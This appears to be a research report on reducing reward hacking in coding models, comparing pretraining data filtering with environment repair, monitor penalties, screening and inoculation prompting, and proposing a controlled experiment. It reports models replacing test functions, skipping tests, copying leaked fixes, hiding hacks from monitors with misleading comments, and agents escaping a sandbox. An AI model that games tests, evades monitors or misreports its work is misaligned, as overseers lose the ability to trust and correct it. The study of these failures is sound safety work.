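Running a classifier with 224 million parameters, the size of the final one in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, over the entire corpus would take about 0.25% of the computation needed to train a model with 30 billion active parameters on that corpus. Running it only on test code would take less than 0.01%. These estimates use the rule of thumb that running a model over a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter and training on the token takes about six.

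A language-model judge is larger but processes less text. Running a 30-billion-parameter judge on the 27 billion tokens that the rules flagged, plus nine times as much context from the surrounding project, would add about 0.3% to the computation. Collecting that context for millions of files may well be harder than running the judge.

People's time is the scarcer resource. Zhang and colleagues spent about 1,000 hours inspecting 50,000 pairs of Java methods and tests to find out what was wrong with their data, at roughly 30 seconds per inspection. Judging whether a skip is evasive takes longer, because the labeller may have to read a bug report or the project's history. If each label took five minutes and two people labelled every example independently, 5,000 examples would take over 800 hours.

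Labellers might not have to mark the exact lines that weaken a test. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, classifiers trained on document or sentence labels were only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens than those trained on token labels. This may not carry over to test-weakening code, because medical text is usually recognisable from its vocabulary, but the motive for skipping a test often isn't clear from the code.

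Filtering requires no extra training run if the developer applies it to the corpus for a model they already planned to train. Finding out whether the filter did any harm requires training a second model that differs only in the filter. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, so the comparison would take far more compute than the filtering.

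### Cleaning code and keeping it correct

Several teams have removed bad code from training data and then measured both the faults and the correctness of the code the model wrote. In the largest of these experiments, Improta and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 4.4 million Python functions. They then fine-tuned a second copy without the functions flagged by a static analyser, a tool that looks for known faults without running the code. The analyser flagged 5% of the functions as low-quality and found syntax errors in nearly another 1%.

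Both models then wrote the same 551,641 functions. Cleaning reduced the share with quality problems from 5.85% to 2.16%. The HumanEval score went from 51% to 50%, a difference of about two problems out of 164, well within chance. HumanEval is too small to rule out a loss of a few points, but across the half a million functions, each model also reproduced the original programmer's version exactly about 11% of the time.

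This is encouraging for filters in general, although Korbak and colleagues' filter for Python style had less clear results on HumanEval. However, Improta and colleagues cleaned only the fine-tuning data, after DeepSeek-Coder had been pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. The model could have retained skills from pretraining that were missing from the cleaned functions. They also left tests out of both versions of the fine-tuning data, so the experiment doesn't show how cleaning affects a model's ability to write tests.

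In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) filtered insecure code from training data, removing about 6% of 113,811 functions. They found no loss of correctness, but they used only five prompts, and one answer from the unfiltered model repeated the same two lines 54 times. Most answers from both the filtered and unfiltered models were wrong, so there was little correctness to lose.

Rewriting can even make a model better at programming. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Code, Better Models*, used a language model to remove "code smells", such as confusing names and needlessly complicated logic, from a well-known collection of Python functions. They fine-tuned three models of about 7 to 16 billion parameters on the original and the cleaned versions. Cleaning cut the smells in the models' own code by 61% to 83%. It also improved their ability to fill in a missing line so that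 the project's tests still passed:

| Model | No fine-tuning | Original data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 73.0% | 66.4% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 81.6% | 78.7% | 88.3% |

Rewriting code can reduce capability because some rewrites break the code. Xue and colleagues checked rewrites in 50 projects with working tests and found that 91.3% kept the function's behaviour. For functions with too many parameters, only 72.4% did, probably because fixing them means changing the code that calls them. Repairing the bug behind a skipped test will often require wider changes too, so the failure rate could be closer to 28% than to 9%. A developer who can't run the tests would add those broken repairs to the corpus.

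Adding text can also reduce capability. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* that received documents about well-behaved AI averaged 45% to 47% on the seven benchmarks, 2 to 4 points below the unfiltered model. When the documents were included throughout pretraining, the score on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%, while the score for following instructions stayed the same. Some of the loss could be due to chance, and none of the benchmarks tests programming.

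Hu and colleagues at Anthropic found that their models passed fewer Python problems after training on invented documents about reward hacking. The models also ended up with lower scores in reinforcement learning for helpfulness. The researchers had trained them on those documents three times over, with nothing else mixed in. A short comment beside each flagged test skip would be a much milder treatment, so these results count more against large sets of invented documents than against comments.

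### Writing and maintaining tests

The best evidence on test writing comes from Zhang and colleagues, who cleaned two Java datasets that pair a method with a test for it, then fine-tuned four models on the original and cleaned versions. Cleaning removed 43.5% of the larger dataset, yet the models trained on the remaining data wrote better tests. Tests from the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama covered 15.9% of the code's branches (the paths a program can take at a condition), up from 12.4%. Summed across the four models, the number of bugs found rose from 60 to 75. A test counted as finding a bug if it failed on the faulty version of a program and passed on the repaired one.

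The researchers mostly removed clutter, such as annotations that took up space in the model's input. Only their last filter targeted weak tests, by dropping those with a predicted branch coverage of 1% or less. Adding it to the other filters raised the number of bugs that CodeLlama found from 15 to 17. It also lowered the share of tests that ran without errors from 37% to 33%, perhaps because more thorough tests are harder to get right. The differences are small, but they suggest that a model doesn't need to see nearly empty tests to write good ones.

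A filter for evasive skips and mocks could do damage that none of these measures would detect. The model's tests could have excellent coverage and still be faulty. If the filter removed most legitimate skips along with the evasive ones, the model might write a test that fails on every computer without a graphics card, where a programmer would have added a condition to skip it. If the model saw too few mocks, it might write a checkout test that contacts the real payment service.

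The intervention may harm a model's ability to maintain code more than its ability to write new code. When an outside library breaks, it can be sensible to mark one test as an expected failure and link to the bug report. A model that has learned never to do this might rewrite working code to get around the library's bug, or give up. Nobody seems to have measured how well models handle such cases before and after filtering.

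### Filtering tokens instead of files

Filtering individual tokens is one way to protect the legitimate code. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compares this with document filtering by trying to remove medical knowledge from a model without harming its knowledge of biology. The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and learned from educational web pages. In one experiment, each filter removed between 3% and 50% of the tokens, depending on how strict it was set to be. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering preserved more knowledge of biology than document filtering.

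The gap was largest in the biggest models. A model trained with a placeholder in place of each medical token needed over 7,000 times as much computation as a model trained on unfiltered text to predict medical text equally well. With document filtering, it needed about 30 times as much.

Token filtering slightly reduced scores on biology questions, which were close in subject to the removed material, but had no effect on other sciences or the humanities. If filtering test-weakening code works the same way, it would make the model worse at legitimate testing, the skill closest to what was removed, without affecting general programming.

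Filtering is sensitive to labelling mistakes. When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold, which removed nearly all the medical text along with a good deal of other text. Large enough models still learned the non-medical material from what remained. A developer could also lower the threshold when filtering test code, but this would remove most of the legitimate test skips too, and those might be too rare for a model to learn from the few that remained.

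### Recognising gamed tests

A model that reviews code or monitors another model has to recognise test-weakening. In the medical study, filtered models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered ones, and the gap was smaller for larger models. After refusal training on medical questions, the model with placeholders refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing ordinary questions more often. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

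This good result probably doesn't carry over to tests. The researchers attribute it to the filtered model only having to notice that medical text is unfamiliar. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. The researchers say toxic language is different because the model has seen all the words before in harmless settings, so unfamiliarity doesn't help identify it. Skipped tests are like toxic language because the model would still see the skip marker in thousands of legitimate files, and a reviewer has to distinguish legitimate uses of the same line from ones that weaken tests.

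Asking a model about bad code can also underestimate what it has learned. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) found that code models were poor at spotting security flaws when prompted, but that a simple classifier applied to their internal activations did better. Shifting those activations away from the direction associated with flawed code made Qwen2.5-Coder's programs more secure and raised its HumanEval score by 2.1%. A filtered model that fails to spot a gamed test might therefore lack the relevant information, or it might encode that information but be unable to use it in an answer. Testing both the model's answers and its activations would show which is the case.

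### Whether some bad data helps

The most direct argument against filtering is that exposure to bad data makes bad behaviour easier to suppress later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, base it on how models represent concepts. A model has more concepts than dimensions to store them in, so their directions overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other:

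```text
E_i = max |v_i · v_j|  over all j other than i
```

Each v is a direction of length 1. A developer can push against one concept without disturbing the others when the value is near 0, but not when it is near 1. In a toy model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest. Its entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added examples of it.

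They then trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the data. The table shows the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of the text the models wrote when continuing prompts from the ToxiGen dataset. Steering means shifting a model's activations away from toxicity as it writes.

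| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model at first, but less toxic after every treatment. Weak steering barely affected its ability to predict ordinary text, although strong steering damaged it more than the clean model. With steering, the benefit of including 4chan data peaked at a 10% share and then declined. The ability to recognise toxic text kept improving as the share rose, which supports the worry that filtered models would be worse at reviewing code.

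The experiment is a good reason not to assume that removing bad data is always safe. It is weaker evidence about test-weakening code, which is probably rare. Li and colleagues varied the share of toxic data from zero to a large amount, in steps of five percentage points. Nobody knows whether halving an already tiny share would make a concept noticeably more entangled.

### When the later stage rewards the behaviour

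All of Li and colleagues' treatments push against toxicity, whereas reinforcement learning with a leaky test suite would push towards the exploit. Both of their main findings could then count against keeping the bad data. The exposed model starts out behaving worse, which in this setting means a higher p0. It also has a cleaner internal direction for the behaviour, which can be used to strengthen the behaviour as well as weaken it. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* reports that the same method can deliberately make a model write more vulnerable code. Reinforcement learning might use such a direction just as easily, and could raise the rate of exploits without changing much else.

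The experiments on reward hacking also support this. Khalifa and colleagues prevented hacking in Qwen2.5-7B by removing the hacks from its fine-tuning data. The reward in that training favoured the hacks, so even if exposure had made hacking easier to suppress, the training would not have suppressed it. The result in *Alignment Pretraining* that seems to support Li and colleagues came from post-training that discouraged misbehaviour. In that experiment, a model pretrained on stories of misbehaving AI ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one.

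The argument for keeping bad code in pretraining could still hold if the developer uses the model's knowledge of it during reinforcement learning. A classifier on the model's activations might detect an exploit more reliably when the model represents the concept more separately from others. The developer could then withhold the reward, so training would reward the exploit less often or not at all. Exposure to bad code is therefore more likely to help a developer who can reliably detect exploits during reinforcement learning, and to hurt one who can't. Nobody has tested this on code.

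### Tests that would reveal the cost

General benchmarks such as HumanEval would probably miss the capability losses that matter, because a model can solve short programming problems without maintaining a test suite.

A developer can measure test-writing ability with Defects4J, the collection of real Java bugs that Zhang and colleagues used, by checking whether a model's tests distinguish faulty code from repaired code. SWT-Bench, from 2024, does the same for Python. The model reads a bug report and writes a test that should fail before the fix and pass after it. These benchmarks may be easy for the strongest models, but that matters less when comparing two small models that differ only in their training data. Neither benchmark covers legitimate skips and mocks, so the developer would have to add tasks such as testing code that needs unavailable hardware or a paid service.

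Long Code Arena, a 2024 set of benchmarks from JetBrains, includes a task in which the model gets a project and the log of its failed build, and must repair it. The score depends on whether the build passes after the model's changes. A model can sometimes make a build pass by skipping the test that failed, so a filtered model that has lost this habit could score lower while behaving better. The developer should therefore restore the original tests before scoring, except in cases where changing a test is the right repair, which should be scored separately.

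The coding sessions collected by Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian are the obvious starting point for measuring detection of gamed patches, since even the best model they tested was far enough from a perfect score for a difference to show. But an AI model wrote those sessions, and filtering human code might have more effect on how well a model recognises gaming in human code. It would help to add pairs of real commits that contain the same skip marker, one with a sound reason for it and one without. A model that calls both evasive has learned to treat the marker itself as a sign of evasion, which is the most likely side effect of an imprecise filter.

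All of these benchmarks are small for this purpose. If two models each solve about half of the tasks and their results are independent, a benchmark needs about 2,200 tasks for a three-point difference to exceed two standard errors. Giving both models the same tasks reduces that number, since their successes will overlap. Even so, a test with a few hundred tasks could easily miss a loss of two or three points in the skill that the filter is most likely to damage.

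## How it compares with fixes made later in training

After pretraining, a developer can still try to prevent reward hacking by cleaning the fine-tuning examples, repairing the reinforcement learning environments, withholding the reward from rollouts that cheat, or wording the training prompts so that cheating doesn't carry over into normal use. Researchers have tried all four with reinforcement learning, so the evidence for these fixes is more direct than for filtering pretraining data.

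### Cleaning the fine-tuning data

Supervised fine-tuning supplies the last examples a model imitates before reinforcement learning. Removing hacks from these examples has the same purpose as filtering pretraining data, which is to stop the model from learning to produce the exploit, but there is far less data to check. Khalifa and colleagues had only about 16,000 answers to clean, and cleaning them kept Qwen2.5-7B from hacking.

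They also let that model learn from the hacks and then tried to suppress them during reinforcement learning. Penalties and altered prompts both brought hacking below 20%. The prompts worked faster, and larger penalties worked better than smaller ones. But only penalties and clean fine-tuning data preserved the model's ability to solve the task. Developers also need to clean the data only once, whereas a penalty requires them to detect hacks throughout the run.

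### Closing loopholes in the environment

Repairing the environment removes the reward for the exploit without changing the model's habits. If the developer restores the original tests before grading, for example, a model may still try to skip a test, but the attempt gets no reward, so training doesn't reinforce it.

Xiaomi did this on a large scale for *MiMo-V2.6*, where the main problem was models obtaining published fixes. The team deleted build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches that could contain the solution. It also removed every commit made after the task's starting point, cut the environments off from outside networks, and instructed the model not to retrieve existing solutions. The agent that searched for exploits then attacked the environments in rounds until it found none.

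The team also checked whether the tests were sound. One agent attempted each coding task four times, and another compared the attempts with the specification. If a solution passed the tests but looked wrong, the task went back for review. This check is probably the most likely to expose tests that a model could special-case.

Xiaomi continued to audit rollouts during training in case the model found new hacks. For most coding tasks, a grading agent also compared the rollouts and set a rollout's reward to zero if it confirmed that the rollout relied on a leaked or outside answer. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout training for both models. At 25,000 rollouts a step, that could still be almost 500 hacks in a single step, not counting any the grader missed. The figure also seems to count mainly copied answers, so it is weak evidence about how often the models altered tests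 to make them easier to pass.

A smaller comparison is more relevant to test-weakening code. In some runs, the grader also ranked passing solutions by quality and gave the better ones more credit. Without this ranking, the models increasingly relaxed validation, changed configuration to suit the evaluation, and swallowed exceptions (caught errors and ignored them). Cutting off network access would not have prevented any of these workarounds. With the ranking, the models tended to make smaller, more precise changes.

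The environment work alone may not explain the rate of under 2%, because Xiaomi had also put corrected hacks into the midtraining data.

Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

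Searching for loopholes is at least becoming easier to automate. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that directs coding agents to look for exploits in benchmarks, using eight kinds of flaw found in past incidents. A developer could presumably use it on training environments too, since many have similar graders.

Stronger tests may make less difference than expected. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited a public collection of coding tasks with hidden tests and found that 26% of the distinct patches that passed were wrong. New tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches, but adding these tests to the training environment didn't detectably change the model's scores on other tasks. The result may not apply to deliberate exploits, because most of the wrong patches were probably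 honest mistakes and each run had only about 10,000 rollouts.

The study's other finding, which may matter more for reward hacking, is that 74% of the tasks the model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes. On such tasks, cheating may be the only practical way to earn the reward, and the growth equations suggest that exploits spread fastest where honest attempts fail. Training on audited tasks raised scores on two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points. It should also make cheating less rewarding, although the study didn't measure this.

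### Penalising or discarding flagged rollouts

If an exploit still works, the developer can use a monitor to flag it and stop the reward from making it common. *Steering RL Training*, published in December 2025, compares two ways of doing this in the environment where a model can redefine `run_tests()`: subtracting points from a flagged rollout (a penalty) and excluding the rollout from the update (screening).

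The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps on LeetCode programming problems, running each set-up three times and changing only the random seed. At the start, the model exploited the weakness, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. Without an intervention, it was producing more hacks than correct answers after about 80 to 100 steps in every run. In the evaluation after training, it hacked in 79% of cases, and in another 14% it answered correctly but still tried to replace the tests.

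Programmers rarely replace the test function, but the replacements looked like code people write. Some contained only `pass`, some printed results without checking them, and others checked only the easiest cases.

The researchers tried several monitors. One had access to the full set of tests and made no mistakes. Another was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. A third was a language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5.

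| Monitor | Accuracy during training | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe | 80% in the penalty runs | 0% hacking | One run in three learned to hack |
| Judge | About 50% | Still gave protection | Two runs in three learned to hack |

With the perfect monitor, penalties and screening both produced models that programmed better than models trained in an environment without the loophole. This surprised the researchers, who couldn't explain it. With less accurate monitors, the models learned less, because honest answers were also penalized or screened out. At the same accuracy, penalties lowered performance by about 2 points more than screening.

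Hacking rose slightly even with perfect screening, which removed only wrong answers that passed by using a fake test function. Correct answers that also replaced the tests stayed in training and earned the reward, so the model continued to replace tests increasingly often.

The judge was a poor monitor overall, but it caught about 85–95% of the hacks. Its many false alarms harmed learning more than they weakened the protection against hacking, so recall may matter more than overall accuracy when a judge is used to penalize hacks.

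### How large a penalty has to be

One run failed even though its monitor was right 90% of the time. A correct answer earned 3 points, any properly formatted answer earned another 0.5, and the penalty for a detected hack was 3. A hack therefore scored 0.5 if the monitor caught it, the same as an ordinary failure, and 3.5 if it didn't. With 90% caught, hacks averaged 0.8, so the model still scored more by hacking than by failing.

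The general condition is easy to work out. Let C be the reward for passing, P the penalty, r the monitor's recall, and s the share of honest attempts that pass. Leaving out the format points and false alarms, the average rewards are:

```text
exploit           C − rP
honest attempt    sC
```

The exploit earns less than an honest attempt if the penalty P is greater than (1 − s)C/r. On a task the model never solves, a monitor with 90% recall needs a penalty above 3.33. The researchers suggest 4, which would lower a hack's average reward to −0.1, including the format points. But a larger penalty also does more harm when the monitor flags an honest answer.

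If the penalty only cancels the reward, as in this experiment, exploits have an advantage on any problem where the monitor's miss rate is higher than the model's honest success rate. Qwen3-4B initially solved about 20% of the training problems on average, but its success rate was lower on the hard ones. On a problem that the model never solved, even one missed hack would earn a reward that no honest attempt had earned.

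A large enough penalty makes an exploit less common with every update, whatever its starting rate, which a pretraining filter can't do.

Screening can also fail by removing too many rollouts. In one run, the probe flagged more than half of them, which left few in each update. The hacks it missed then made up most of the remaining successes, and hacking became the dominant behaviour within a few steps.

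### Variation between runs

Most runs either stayed almost free of hacking or jumped to between 40% and 60%. Across the imperfect monitors, four screening runs and one penalty run ended above 20%. Three runs is a small sample when outcomes vary this much, because an intervention that fails a third of the time would still succeed in all three about 30% of the time.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* adds a second environment, in which Qwen3-4B discusses medical matters with people and earns part of its reward for flattering them. The best interventions again matched the performance of models trained without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. The results are therefore less likely to depend on one odd weakness in a Python grader.

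### Models that learn to evade the monitor

Penalties and screening can both teach a model to hide its cheating, because any hack that gets past the monitor earns the full reward. In the *Steering RL Training* runs where the model learned to hack, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. In one run, answers grew to over 1,000 tokens, and the judge was worse at assessing long answers. In another, the model added more comments, including some that misdescribed the code. The researchers treat this evidence as suggestive, because few runs failed and other changes might explain the drop.

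Other research suggests the same. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) cites earlier work in which training against a monitor sometimes produced honest models and sometimes produced models that deceived the monitor. It also notes that many studies run their probes on a frozen copy of the model. In a large training run, a probe would more realistically read the model being trained, whose activations change as it learns.

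### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting lets the model hack during training but is meant to stop the habit from carrying over into normal use. The developer adds a prompt that asks for the exploit or describes it as acceptable, then removes the prompt after training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that the model learns to associate the behaviour with this unusual request. Because the request accounts for the cheating, training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the request.

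In *Steering RL Training*, the researchers trained the model with different prompts, then removed the prompts and measured how often it still hacked. In one prompt, they told the model that its only objective was to pass the tests. In another, they presented the task as a search for weaknesses in the environment and invited the model to exploit them. In a third, they described the loophole itself.

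The protection was modest and inconsistent. Some runs had low rates of hacking, while in others the model learned the exploit almost completely. Combining the first prompt with the description of the loophole gave the best protection but also reduced programming performance the most. Developers can't describe a loophole that nobody has found, so they may be unable to use this combination when they most need it.

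Khalifa and colleagues found a similar result. Inoculation reduced the true reward early in training, and the reward only partly recovered. With penalties, the true reward kept improving.

Inoculation has better support as a way to limit the wider effects of hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that it made reward hacking less likely to lead to other misconduct, but they did not measure whether the model kept hacking without the prompt. It may therefore suit a developer who expects some cheating and mainly wants to limit the resulting harm.

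### How often the newest models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on 1 December 2026, gives the broadest recent comparison. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The table includes further results from InternetUA.

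| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates don't measure test-weakening. In one scenario, for example, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was using. Still, the results show that some developers have made cheating rare in finished models, at least in these scenarios.

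Other tests give much higher rates. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents built on six frontier models learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. That rose to 94% after they saw a teammate's accepted cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still copied it. That last result is a reason for caution about relabelling, because many agents copied what they saw despite a clear sign of disapproval, although they saw it while working and not in training. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute also reports cheating in every one of its capability evaluations.

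A low score may also mean that a model recognises the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small and tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. Adding a line to the prompt that called the task part of a benchmark reduced the rate to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%.

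OpenAI's recent system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, cover related behaviour. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests for deception about coding work and for whether the model declines a planted shortcut. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers "blocker deception", where a model doesn't mention an obstacle that stopped it from doing the work. A model that rarely games tests could still mislead its user in this way.

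None of these rates is evidence that cleaner pretraining data reduced cheating. Gray Swan doesn't explain the differences between models, which could come from the alignment training that OpenAI describes in the GPT-6 Astra card, better environments, monitors or data. Xiaomi comes closest to crediting a change in data, but its corrected examples were used in midtraining and came from the model's own hacks.

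### Comparing the options

No experiment has compared all of these methods, so the ratings below are judgements. "Unknown exploits" are those the developer has not identified when training starts.

| Option | Cost | Speed of revision | Unknown exploits | Risk of hiding the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or relabel pretraining data | Low to apply, high to test | Slow: usually waits for the next model | Some, if they come from the same habit | Low: there is no monitor to evade |
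| Clean fine-tuning data | Low | Fast: repeat the later stages | Some, for the same reason | Low |
| Close loopholes | High: every environment needs work | Fast: repairs can continue during training | Few, until a person or agent finds them | Low, but the model may keep the habit |
| Penalise flagged rollouts | Moderate: a monitor checks every rollout | Fast | Those that the monitor can recognise | High |
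| Screen flagged rollouts | Moderate, plus the discarded rollouts | Fast | Those that the monitor can recognise | High, since missed hacks still pay |
| Inoculation prompting | Very low | Fast | Good in principle if the prompt is general | Moderate: similar prompts may bring it back |

The compute and money needed for monitoring depend on the set-up. In *Steering RL Training*, a run with the probe took about 3.5 hours on five H200 chips, compared with 3 hours on four without it, which is nearly 50% more chip time. Grading accounted for 12.7% of the $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its larger model, or about $330,000, although much of that work was ranking honest solutions.

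### The case for acting in pretraining

The best argument for filtering is that it doesn't depend on knowing where the loopholes are. Developers can repair only the weaknesses that somebody has found, and a monitor may miss exploits unlike those it was designed to catch. If different exploits share a general habit, weakening that habit early could provide some protection against all of them. Filtering also gives the model no reward for deceiving a monitor.

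Filtering or relabelling the pretraining data may also make later fixes work better. Suppose the only penalty for a caught exploit is losing the reward, and the model solves 5% of its tasks honestly. A monitor then needs to catch more than 95% of exploits to make cheating earn less than honest work. If a filter delays the first exploits until the model solves 20% of its tasks, the monitor only needs to catch more than 80%. Where screening removes flagged rollouts, fewer early exploits would also leave more rollouts in each update. Khalifa and colleagues' models abandoned honest methods that already worked, but nothing in those runs penalised the exploit.

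How much time the filter gains depends on how long each training step takes. In the earlier growth model, a filter with 45% recall delays exploits by about nine steps, which is eight minutes at the speed of the small Qwen runs. Steps in a large production run take much longer, so nine of them might give an audit enough time to find the loophole.

### The case against it

A pretraining filter is slow to correct. If the developer finds during reinforcement learning that the filter missed an important pattern or made the model worse at skipping tests when it is legitimate to do so, they may have to pretrain another model. Later fixes are easier to revise. Testing a new penalty on Qwen3-4B cost about $60 per run, and Xiaomi could keep repairing its environments while the main run continued.

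The filter also targets many of the exploits that are easiest to deal with later. A grader that runs its own copy of the tests defeats skip markers and deleted assertions without judging intent. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may find the plan stated openly, as in this example quoted in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026): "We can circumvent verify to always return true." Copied fixes and sandbox escapes are harder to prevent, and a filter for test-weakening code does little about either.

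Special-casing is the main exception, because it can get past hidden tests and may look like ordinary code to a monitor. A filter that could find and reduce it would fill a gap in the later defences. For skipped tests and vacuous assertions, a developer with a limited budget would do better to secure the grader first.

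## How to test the proposal directly

Researchers could test the proposal directly by training several copies of one model on data that differs only in its test-weakening code, then giving them all the same reinforcement learning. A well-funded academic group could do this for roughly $300,000.

### Six versions of the data

The group would run one detector over the corpus and use the flagged code to make six versions, or arms, of the training data.

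| Arm | Change to the data | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | None | How often the model hacks by default |
| Targeted removal | Remove the flagged code | Whether filtering works |
| Random removal | Remove the same amount of other test code | Whether less test code of any kind has the same effect |
| Labelling | Mark the flagged code "bad" and other code "good" | Whether labels do better than removal |
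| Rewriting | Replace each evasive change with a repair | Whether a good example helps |
| Added code | Add nine times as much evasive code again | Whether such code affects hacking at all |

A fair test compares removing the flagged code with removing randomly chosen code. If both reduce reward hacking relative to training on the unfiltered data, the cause may be that the models learned less about tests. The randomly chosen code should match the flagged code in programming language and file length, and researchers should replace the removed code in both datasets with text from the same sources.

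The added-code arm checks that the experiment can detect an effect. If ten times the usual amount of evasive code changes nothing, removing half the usual amount probably won't either. If adding evasive code increases hacking but removing it doesn't reduce hacking, the detector may have missed too much of that code.

The labelling arm needs the word "good" in its reinforcement learning prompts. The group should put the same word in every arm's prompts to keep the later training identical, although the other models won't have learned it as a label. A seventh arm could test corrected hacks like those in *MiMo-V2.6*.

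### Pretraining from scratch or changing only midtraining

The cost depends mostly on the choice of training stage. *Alignment Pretraining* used 20,000 H100 hours per model, or about 36 hours per billion tokens. The table applies that rate to the data for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) price an H100 hour at $2 in *Olmo 3*.

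| Design | Tokens per run | H100 hours per run | Six arms, three runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat Olmo 3's pretraining | 5.9 trillion | 215,000 | 3.9 million hours, $7.7 million |
| Shorter pretraining from scratch | 550 billion | 20,000 | 360,000 hours, $720,000 |
| Midtraining only, full mixture | 100 billion | 3,600 | 65,000 hours, $130,000 |
| Midtraining only, small sample | 10 billion | 360 | 6,500 hours, $13,000 |

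Pretraining from scratch gives the clearest answer about filtering, because the model never reads the code that the filter removes. But a model trained on 550 billion tokens may be too weak for the second half of the experiment. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* couldn't use tools or reason over long contexts. If a model almost never solves a coding task honestly, hacking is its main way to earn reward, and the result may not apply to a competent model.

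Changing only midtraining avoids this problem, because every arm starts from the same Olmo 3 checkpoint, which has already learned to program. Ettinger and colleagues released the data for every stage, including the pool of about 2 trillion tokens from which they chose the 100 billion used in midtraining. The group could search the unused part of that pool for the extra evasive code. The midtraining mixture also contains instructions and worked reasoning, so the detector has to work on these as well as on ordinary code files.

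However, the checkpoint has already learned from whatever test-weakening code was in its pretraining data, so a midtraining-only experiment couldn't show what happens to a model that never learned to weaken tests. Filtering from the start might still work even if removing the code at midtraining had no effect, and if removal did help, the experiment wouldn't show how much more a full filter would add. Even the direction of the effect could change with the training stage, as it did for the stories of misbehaving AI in *Alignment Pretraining*.

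Ettinger and colleagues also released checkpoints from partway through pretraining. As a compromise, the group could start from one with about 500 billion tokens left and filter all the remaining data. This would take about as much compute as the short run from scratch but produce a model that is much better at programming.

It makes sense to run all six arms in midtraining first. If any arm changes the amount of hacking, the group can repeat that arm and its control from an earlier checkpoint. If even the added-code arm has no effect, the case for spending $720,000 is much weaker.

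### Later training and the choice of loopholes

Golechha and colleagues have published most of what the later stages need. The group running the test could take their Olmo 3 pipeline and replace its invented documents with the data for the six arms. It should first remove any hacks from the pipeline's 100,000 instruction-tuning examples, since about 190 examples of hacking were enough to make one of Khalifa and colleagues' models hack.

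Instruction tuning might also hide a difference between the arms. A few runs that apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model would help to show whether it does. Ettinger and colleagues trained some models this way, partly so that others could study how pretraining data affects the result. They removed overlaps between the reinforcement learning problems and the earlier training data.

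The loopholes should include some that resemble human code and some that don't. Suitable examples of the first kind are:

- the Countdown task from Khalifa and colleagues, with its exact true reward;
- the two environments in *SimHack*, one with replaceable tests and one with visible examples;
- the EleutherAI problems whose checker counts a skipped test as a pass.

The exploits reported by Golechha and colleagues, such as altering the pytest report, are rare in human code, so they can serve as a comparison. If filtering reduces only the exploits that are common in human code, it has probably weakened a specific habit. If it reduces both kinds, it may have weakened a general tendency to cheat, which would be much more valuable.

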